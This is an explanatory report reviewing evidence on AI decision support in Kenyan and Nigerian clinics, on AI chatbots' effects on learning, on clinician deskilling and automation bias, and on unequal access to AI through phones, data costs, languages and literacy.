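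Two reviewers grading the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A bigger worry is that the reviewers saw only the notes, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. An officer who explains the warning signs to a mother but doesn't write that down would look worse to the reviewers than one who does both.

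The tool had little effect without encouragement. In February, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The software also ran silently for officers without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. At first, officers who saw the red alerts left the problem unresolved almost as often as officers who didn't. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual officers, and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed near 40 per cent in the group without it. Officers with AI also came to need fewer corrections. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the notes came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent.

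Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three in five did not answer. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also an imperfect measure of the quality of care. Those given inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9 per cent) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

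### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients in their own, which was designed to measure patient outcomes. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the AI phoned each patient after 3 and 14 days. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported problem. They counted a treatment failure if the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

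Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). The main result, however, is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and a ratio below 1 favours the AI. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The unadjusted ratio points slightly the other way:

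(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08

Raw and adjusted figures can disagree like this when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. In this invented example, the AI does better at both clinics and worse overall:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
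| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

In the example, most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failure is common, and this outweighs the AI's benefit when the clinics are pooled. The adjustment removes the problem by comparing patients within each clinic.

In the real trial, clinics also contributed unevenly to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients seen with AI but 9 per cent of those seen without it, while Pipeline supplied 2 and 13 per cent. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely reason. Their analysis adjusts for differences between officers and between clinics. Its estimates favour the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate is very uncertain.

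The adjusted figure is therefore fairer, though it relies more on a statistical model based on fewer than 200 failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, describes the result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, but that is the fall in the adjusted odds. The actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

### Better plans, similar prescriptions

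Six family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the trial's consultations. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70 per cent higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, which goes a little further than the evidence. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the ratings partly reflect the model's writing.

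When the researchers looked at specific decisions, they found little change.

| Decision | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of 38°C or more who got antibiotics | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Those with correct antibiotic treatment, including none | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Antimalarials given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
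| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Those who then started treatment | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and most of the groups are too small to rule out a useful improvement. But if the AI had changed treatment as much as it changed the notes, some sign of that should have appeared here.

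The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92 per cent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the alerts' advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The physicians thought the officers' choice was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases.

Even a yellow alert from AI Consult can lead to a serious diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought it was a cold until the alert prompted her to check the heart because the pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

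Officers may also follow the wrong advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,469 consultations from 2024, when officers still had to ask for advice. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8 per cent), and officers at least partly adopted 67 of these (58 per cent). The researchers report that officers acted on only 22 per cent of beneficial advice.

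This may be because bad advice was often easier to adopt, not because officers preferred it. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually means changing a plan. The model also made errors of its own, such as reading "FGC", the officers' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and treating an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude as a warning sign.

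### Why better notes did not mean fewer failures

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1. Few things a clinic could do would have so large an effect. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the number of patients needed to detect that reliably is roughly

2 × 1.5 × 7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 32,000

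The 2 is for the two groups, the 1.5 is the trial's allowance for patients sharing an officer, and the 7.85 is the standard multiplier for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. If the true effect were half as large, at 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000, the trial would need about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR the same number for a trial able to detect a meaningful difference.

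The 2025 study also suggests an effect of about that size. Its reviewers found treatment errors in about 57 visits per 100, but only 2 patients per 100 in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused all of those failures, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, which would then mean roughly 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000 visits. This estimate assumes that the prevented errors were as dangerous as the rest, but they may have been more or less dangerous.

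The trial's result doesn't contradict the earlier study. Three in five of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many of them would have got better whatever the officer prescribed. A tool can therefore correct many unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions without changing how many patients are ill two weeks later. But 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about 1,000 fewer a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, which would be well worth four cents a patient.

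Ignored alerts probably reduced the effect as well. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the 2025 study suggests that coaching matters. Care with and without AI may also have been too similar to show much difference. If Agweyu and colleagues assigned officers to new groups, about half of those without AI had just used it for up to 11 weeks and may have remembered what they learned. Officers could also talk to each other, and Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so its standard of care was probably higher than at most Kenyan clinics.

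A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, but perhaps by less than one would hope. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that models had improved rapidly since the version of GPT-4o used in Penda's study, and that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor". The trial's physicians approved of most of the red alerts even with GPT-4o, but those alerts don't show what the model missed. In the 2025 study, reviewers found treatment errors in 34 per cent of the visits that AI Consult had left green for treatment. A better model could catch more of these errors, though the officer would still have to act on its advice.

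### The same patients, seen by a doctor

AI may also improve notes much more than it improves care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with funding from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the patient without using either plan, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

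After receiving the LLM's feedback, the 21 health workers changed the prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and the diagnoses for 41 per cent. They said that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of consultations.

The doctors who had seen the patients mostly disagreed. They found at least one error in 64 per cent of the original plans. The share was less than one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out a needed drug slightly less often, but they also included more useless tests.

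Abaluck and colleagues then gave the plans for 59 of these patients to more highly trained doctors from a university and a teaching hospital, who had only the written records. The share of plans in which these reviewers found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The doctors who had met these 59 patients saw an improvement of 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had picked patients whose original plans looked especially harmful or whose two plans differed sharply, so neither figure applies to patients in general. But the gap between the two figures is a reason for caution about the Kenyan studies, where reviewers also worked from notes.

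Laboratory tests provided an objective check. About 11 per cent of the patients in the anaemia comparison had the condition. The LLM's feedback raised the share of patients whom health workers would have tested from 9 to 14.5 per cent, but the share who had anaemia and would have been missed fell only from 10.0 to 9.8 per cent. Almost all of the extra tests would have gone to people without anaemia. The feedback was more useful for malaria, where it removed some unnecessary tests. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

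The doctors are an imperfect standard, since they also missed nearly all of the anaemia. The patients were sicker than those these health workers normally treat alone, and the health workers said they would have referred 77 per cent of them to a doctor. Because the doctors treated everyone, the study can't show whether either plan would have made patients healthier.

Much of the disagreement between the two sets of doctors concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM recommended more treatment for these patients, and the university doctors expected more benefit from that treatment than the clinic's doctors did. The university doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic's doctors may have doubted that the patients they had met would keep taking the drugs. A 14-day follow-up like the one in Kenya could not settle the disagreement, because treatment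 for high blood pressure mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later.

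## Dependence and lost practice

Kenyan clinical officers needed fewer corrections the longer they used AI Consult, which suggests they were learning from it. But people can get worse at a task when a machine helps them with it. The word "dependence" covers four different problems of this kind.

| Problem | How it happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never learning a skill | The AI does the practice that would have built the skill | Beginners learn with or without AI, then take an unaided test |
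| Losing a skill | A trained person stops exercising it | The same people work unaided before and after a period with AI, alongside colleagues who never had it |
| Accepting wrong advice | The AI is usually right, so people stop checking it | Researchers plant errors in the AI's advice and count how often people follow them |
| Neglecting other useful work | Asking the AI replaces reading, discussion or a question to the teacher | Researchers record everything people do, with AI and without it |

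These problems can occur separately. A doctor who reads scans well on her own may still accept an AI's wrong suggestion, and testing her without the AI would not reveal this. A student may skip class discussions because a chatbot answers his questions, and still pass the exam.

### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known evidence that AI can stop pupils learning is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils in three grades in Turkey. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. All then took an exam on the same material without AI. The results below come mainly from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

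| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If the pupils without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, those with the plain chatbot would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 on the exam. Those with the tutor would have averaged 91 in practice and about 40 on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were working.

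*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton (*How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*) that students ask for help too early and so lose the "productive struggle" of working on a problem. The hints largely prevented the harm but did not raise exam scores, even though pupils solved more than twice as many practice problems.

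GPT-4 made more mistakes in mathematics than today's models do, so some pupils may have learned its errors. A newer model would mostly remove that cause of harm, but it would also make copying more rewarding because more of the copied answers would be correct.

Something similar may be happening outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an adaptive mathematics platform in the United States to compare word problems, which were easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on word problems when working unsupervised, but not when supervised. In supervised tests, students then did worse on word problems than on graph problems, although their unsupervised results seemed to improve.

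The researchers could not tell which students used AI, and other things changed in those years. But another explanation would have to account for why students got worse at word problems in particular and sped up only when unsupervised.

### Asking for an explanation or for the essay

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. In spring 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent did. The others could use the web and the library but not AI.

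Students then took a short test without any help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, all the students took a longer, unannounced test, again without help. The gap was then 3.9 points (0.21 SD). If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it that day, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty.

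Some students broke the rules on the first test, and rule-breaking was more common among those who had been allowed AI. Leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. The result from a week later is more trustworthy, though less precise, because nobody broke the rules then.

How students used the chatbot may explain why the results differ from those in Turkey. A student who asks why carbon capture is expensive, reads the reply and then writes a paragraph about it still has to decide what matters, connect it to what she has read and find the words. If she asks for the paragraph itself, the chatbot does all of that, and she may remember little of what the paragraph says. Contractor and Reyes call the first use augmentation and the second automation.

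Researchers read the students' chats and classified 61 per cent of AI users as augmenting, 9 per cent as automating and 27 per cent as doing both. Graders rated the automating students' essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. On a test without AI a week later, the automating students wrote slightly worse essays than the comparison group, while students who had asked for explanations still scored 0.24 SD higher.

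However, 9 per cent of about 70 users is only six students, and they chose to use AI that way. They may have cared less about the topic. Experiments that randomly assign guidance are a better test. Gallegos gave students at a Chilean university advice on how to use a course chatbot to learn for their final exam. This raised their exam scores by 0.21 SD and their pass rate by 12 percentage points. But in an experiment by Franco and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, written guidance led students to paste questions less but didn't raise their exam scores.

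Contractor and Reyes also fixed the time available, and their students had little else to do in the room. At home, a student can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI mainly harmed those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI did as well in exams as those who didn't, provided they spent as long on their homework.

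Experiments do not usually find that AI harms learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies that gave students AI during a learning task and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, though, so the result is weaker evidence about the chatbots that students choose for themselves.

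Students may not notice whether they are learning. A week after studying without AI, students in the comparison group guessed that using it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect.

### A chatbot in Maryland's courses

The University of Maryland trial is much larger, and its results are harder to interpret. Jing Liu told Barshay that he released it alongside his study of Goblins in October 2026 to show that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, had asked for a trial before offering its AI study assistant to all 40,000 students. She is also one of the paper's authors, so it is reassuring that they published an unflattering result.

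In the autumn of 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to add an AI tutor to their course websites. The other instructors taught as usual. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials that the instructor selected.

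Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 SD. If the assistant had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance 5 to 10 times in 100. Homework scores did not improve, and first-generation students seemed to be hurt most.

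The drop in engagement was even larger. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had 0.90 SD lower participation in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes. Their students were also active on the course website on fewer days (0.51 SD) and viewed fewer pages (0.37 SD). Some of the drop may be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't need to look it up. Skipping a quiz or a discussion is more serious. Users of the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions.

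Only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant, so these results are a less clear case of students neglecting other useful work than they first appear. Brendan Bartanen, an education researcher, makes this low use his main objection. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he notes that about two-fifths of those users had a single session and that most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. He would have expected so little use to have no detectable effect.

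The arithmetic supports him. If access affected only the students who used the assistant, the average effect on each of them would have to be

0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

That fall in grades would be nearly as large as the gain Bloom reported from personal tutoring, even though many users opened the tool only once. The same calculation for participation gives about 6 SD, which is not believable.

If the effects are real, most of them must have come about some other way. Instructors with the assistant may have set fewer online activities or answered fewer questions themselves. Students may have taken the official chatbot as permission to use others, and Liu and colleagues say readers have to take the wider availability of AI into account. The effects could also be due to chance. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, who both set the activities and gave the grades, so a few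 strict markers in one group could make a noticeable difference.

Bartanen also doubts that the trial tested tutoring. The assistant answered questions directly unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, and only two instructors were using that mode at the end of term. About 74 per cent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues accept that their results don't apply to more structured tutors.

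Rice said in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) that the university had no clear findings. It has not yet extended the assistant to everyone, which seems the right response. The trial is weak evidence that using an AI tutor lowers grades, but good evidence that adding a chatbot to a course website does little by itself to get students to use it.

Other evidence suggests that using AI need not reduce students' other work. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam, and found that those students learned more and did not read less. At UMass Amherst, an economics class of 29 that used AI with structured guidance was more engaged than a class of 28 that did not use AI, though its exam scores were no higher.

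### Colonoscopists when the software is off

Relying on AI may keep students from learning a skill and may cause experienced doctors to lose one they already have. The main evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software, which is not an LLM, can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor who gets used to the marks may search less carefully without them.

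In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI software at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it reflects a loss of skill, then for about six of every 100 patients examined, the doctors found no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one.

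But Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The season was different, and the patients may have been too, especially if doctors tended to use the software for those they thought most likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the software, also urges caution about the finding.

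The October 2026 review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A small study suggests the opposite effect in beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors in Kraków and found that those who had trained with the software did better than those who had not. Six doctors are far too few to settle the matter, but it is plausible that the software's on-screen marks teach beginners what to look for, even if they let experts' attention wander.

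### Following wrong advice

Clinicians can fail to use skills they still have when an AI suggests an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists in Germany to rate breast scans, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was deliberately wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

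Qazi and colleagues found the same weakness with an LLM in a 2025 experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for their diagnoses, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Since the errors affected only half of their cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

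Planted errors are not typical of a good model's errors, and doctors may take more care with real patients. But the pattern fits the Kenyan audit, in which officers often went along with potentially harmful advice, even if only by leaving their own mistakes uncorrected.

A better model won't necessarily solve this. Suppose a model gives wrong advice to 10 per cent of patients and the clinician catches four errors out of five. The clinician then misses wrong advice for 2 per cent of patients. If a newer model is wrong for only 3 per cent, but the clinician has come to trust it and catches one error in five, the clinician misses wrong advice for 2.4 per cent of patients, slightly more than with the older model.

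Having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's may help. Walker and colleagues report that students who work independently first can become less quick to trust AI. In a clinic this would take time, and a clinical officer with 11 minutes per patient has little to spare.

### Some skills may not be worth keeping

A common reply is that people once had the same fears about calculators. Few adults can still work out a square root by hand, and this does them no harm. On this view, skills that AI has made obsolete are not worth protecting.

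Research on calculators partly supports the reply. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept up their pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except the fourth, where regular use seemed to harm them. The exception may matter for AI because fourth graders, aged nine and ten, are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them.

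Unlike a calculator, which is almost never wrong and only carries out steps the user has chosen, an LLM can also choose the steps, and it is sometimes wrong in ways that are hard to spot. People therefore need to keep the skills that let them check its work, and these depend on the task.

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than working it out. If a chatbot says that x is 4 in the equation 5x − 3 = 2x + 9, a student can substitute 4 into both sides and get 17 each time. She needs arithmetic and an understanding of what an equation means, but not the ability to rearrange one. If the equation came from a word problem, she also has to know whether it was the right equation, which this check doesn't show. She will also need to rearrange equations in later mathematics, so a skill she could leave to a chatbot this year may be the basis for next year's work.

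Medicine offers fewer easy checks than algebra, where a student can test a solution by substituting it into the equation. The Kenyan officer who got a red alert about metronidazole had to know what the drug was for and why the laboratory result mattered. She would have needed much of the same knowledge to prescribe correctly without the alert. Doctors can more safely stop memorising things they would look up anyway, such as the dose of a rarely used drug.

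The calculator argument also assumes that the tool will be there. Power cuts and lost connections interrupted lessons in Sierra Leone, and a clinic can lose its AI in the same way. The colonoscopy figures show what is at stake. Randomised trials suggested that the software raises detection, though *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this. Suppose that it finds adenomas in 4 more patients per 100 when it is on, and that relying on it costs doctors 6 per 100 when it is off, as in Poland. If it is on for a share *s* of procedures, patients gain overall only when

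4 × *s* > 6 × (1 − *s*), or *s* > 0.6

A hospital could accept the loss of skill if it always has the software on, but not if it has it for half of its patients. In that case, it would do better to keep its doctors in practice or not buy the software.

### Beyond the first few weeks

Hardly anyone has measured these effects over years. In the American studies where Walker and colleagues found that gains lasted, the follow-up tests came only three days to a week later. The Maryland trial lasted one semester and measured grades, not what students could do afterwards. The Polish study covered the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, so it can't show whether the doctors' unaided detection kept falling, levelled off or recovered.

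Long trials are also becoming harder to run, because few people don't already use AI. More than 80 per cent of Middlebury students used it at the time of Contractor and Reyes's experiment, and Maryland's comparison students could use any public chatbot. A trial that gave half of a university's students an AI tutor for four years would mostly measure the effect of adding one more tool to the AI that students already use.

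Researchers can still randomise how people use AI, as Gallegos did, and test them without it a year or two later. More simply, hospitals could turn the software off for a random sample of colonoscopies each month and track what each doctor finds. That would show whether doctors were losing skill and give them some of the practice they need to keep it.

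## Who can reach the tools and who gains most

Even when AI is free, some people can't get it, and some who have it gain less from it than others do. A cheaper phone narrows the gap in access, but it doesn't help a pupil who has a tablet and can't follow the hints on it.

### Phones, data and power

About 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion do not, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). The share of people online is much higher in rich countries than in poor ones.

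| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | Over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G signal | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Lack of network coverage explains little of why people are offline. The mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, counts 3.4 billion people who don't use mobile internet, and 3.1 billion of them live where there is a mobile broadband signal. GSMA's total is higher than ITU's because its users include only people who go online with their own mobile device, while ITU also includes those who borrow a phone or use a computer at school. In Africa, mobile broadband covers 92 per cent of people but only 28 per cent use it on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage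 gap in Africa*.

The biggest obstacle is the price of a phone. At the end of 2025, a basic handset with internet access cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 per cent of a month's income, and 76 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The AI boom is making this worse, because data centres are competing with phone makers for memory chips. Memory prices more than doubled in the half-year to early 2026, then rose by another 80 to 90 per cent over the next three months. GSMA had calculated that almost 1.6 billion people who live within mobile coverage could afford a $30 smartphone, but it no longer considers that price achievable. GSMA has an interest in the argument because its members would gain from cheaper phones, but memory prices have indeed risen.

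At the price in the Kenyan trial, $30 would pay for an LLM's advice on 750 patients, so someone without a phone would spend more on the phone than on the advice.

Users also need a data plan. A monthly mobile data plan costs 1.2 per cent of average income in the median country and 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries, about three times the usual target of 2 per cent. People poorer than average pay a larger share. If the average income is $100 a month, the plan costs $6.10, which is 12 per cent of the income of someone who lives on $50. Home broadband costs more than a quarter of average income in low-income countries, according to ITU's *Affordability of ICT services* (2025). Text chats use very little data, so even a small bundle would cover many questions, but voice and photographs use far more.

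About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to a 2025 report by the World Bank and other agencies. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI: electricity, connectivity and computing.

Women are less likely than men to have access. Worldwide, 74 per cent of women use the internet, compared with 79 per cent of men. In low- and middle-income countries, women are 12 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). The gap is 26 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 25 per cent in South Asia, and it tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in towns.

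This matters for children's health because women ask ChatGPT about a child more often than men do in most of the countries Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied. A mother who shares her husband's phone may have to wait until evening to ask about a fever, and she may not want to leave some questions in the chat history.

### Who uses AI now

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI, according to Microsoft figures in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 16.2 per cent in the Global South.

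IT之家 reports that the gap is still widening, which is true in percentage points. In the first quarter the shares were 27.5 per cent in the North and 15.4 per cent in the South, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), so the gap grew from 12.1 points to 12.6. But use grew slightly faster in the South in relative terms, by 5.2 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent in the North. If both rates continued, the gap in points would keep widening for years, even as the South slowly caught up in relative terms.

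The figures for poor countries are probably the least reliable. Microsoft starts with anonymous records from its own products, then adjusts for people's access to devices and for phone use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). Most people in poorer countries go online by phone, so the estimates there depend heavily on the phone adjustment.

Low use doesn't always mean lack of access. The United States ranks 21st in AI use, at 33 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, though most American adults could open a free chatbot. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. But AI use is lower in Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, than in other countries with similar GDP and internet access.

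### Languages with little text

An LLM learns a language from examples, and its training data contains far more English than Yoruba or Luganda. Some of what it learns in English carries over, so a model that has learned from English texts that fever with a stiff neck can mean meningitis may also make that connection when a user writes in Luganda. But it may not recognise the user's words for a stiff neck, or it may explain the danger in a phrase the user misunderstands. Developers also have fewer speakers of these languages to rate the model's replies and fewer tests to expose its mistakes.

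The software that divides text into tokens also breaks words into more pieces in languages that were less common in its training data. The same answer in those languages takes more tokens, so it costs more and uses up a free plan's limits sooner.

The size of the problem depends on the language and is shrinking. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published the model's results on translated versions of a general knowledge test that includes medicine and school mathematics. GPT-5 got about 90 per cent right in Hindi and Bengali, much the same as in French or Spanish. It got about 88 per cent right in Swahili and about 81 per cent in Yoruba, where it made nearly twice as many mistakes as in Hindi. The test uses professionally translated multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure whether a model understands a worried parent's own words.

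The medical result from Rwanda is more encouraging, because the questions came from community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues found that the models answered slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still better than local clinicians, though nobody in the study had to act on the models' answers.

Open-weight models have lagged further behind. In 2024 Adelani and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems, general knowledge and logic in 17 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. The best open-weight model reached about 60 per cent of GPT-4o's performance. Translating the questions into English first helped some models, but in a real conversation a translation error could misstate a symptom or a calculation. Newer open-weight models are much better overall, but a health ministry that wants the independence they offer should test them in the languages its patients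 speak.

More people may also use AI if models handle their language better. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia, led by South Korea, Thailand and Japan, to models' improvement in Asian languages. All three countries have plenty of digital text and customers who can pay. Developers have less commercial reason to make the same effort for Malawi's languages.

### Voice, text messages and offline models

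In 2024 about 739 million adults could not read and write at a basic level, according to UNESCO, and nearly two-thirds of them were women. Others can read a little but struggle with a long reply, or write in a way that models handle badly. In an experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, typing errors and hesitant wording made models more likely to recommend staying at home. This suggests that people who write poorly could find it harder to ask for advice and also get worse advice.

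People who talk to an AI don't need to read or type. But speech recognition is trained on recordings, which are even scarcer than text for many languages. A voice app also needs a smartphone and more mobile data than a text chat. Privacy can be a problem too, since a woman asking about a pregnancy may not want others in the house to hear. An AI that answers ordinary phone calls would work on the most basic phone, but someone would have to pay for the calls.

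Text messages reach people who have a phone but no internet, and the gap between phone ownership and internet use in low-income countries suggests there are many of them. But a message holds only 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, so a typical 300-word chatbot reply of about 1,800 characters would take 12 messages. In Amharic or Hindi script, a message holds only 70 characters, and a reply of the same length would take 26. A service would have to keep its answers very short, which could help people find the important part. Users also couldn't send it a photograph of a rash or a worksheet, and it would be useless to anyone who can't read.

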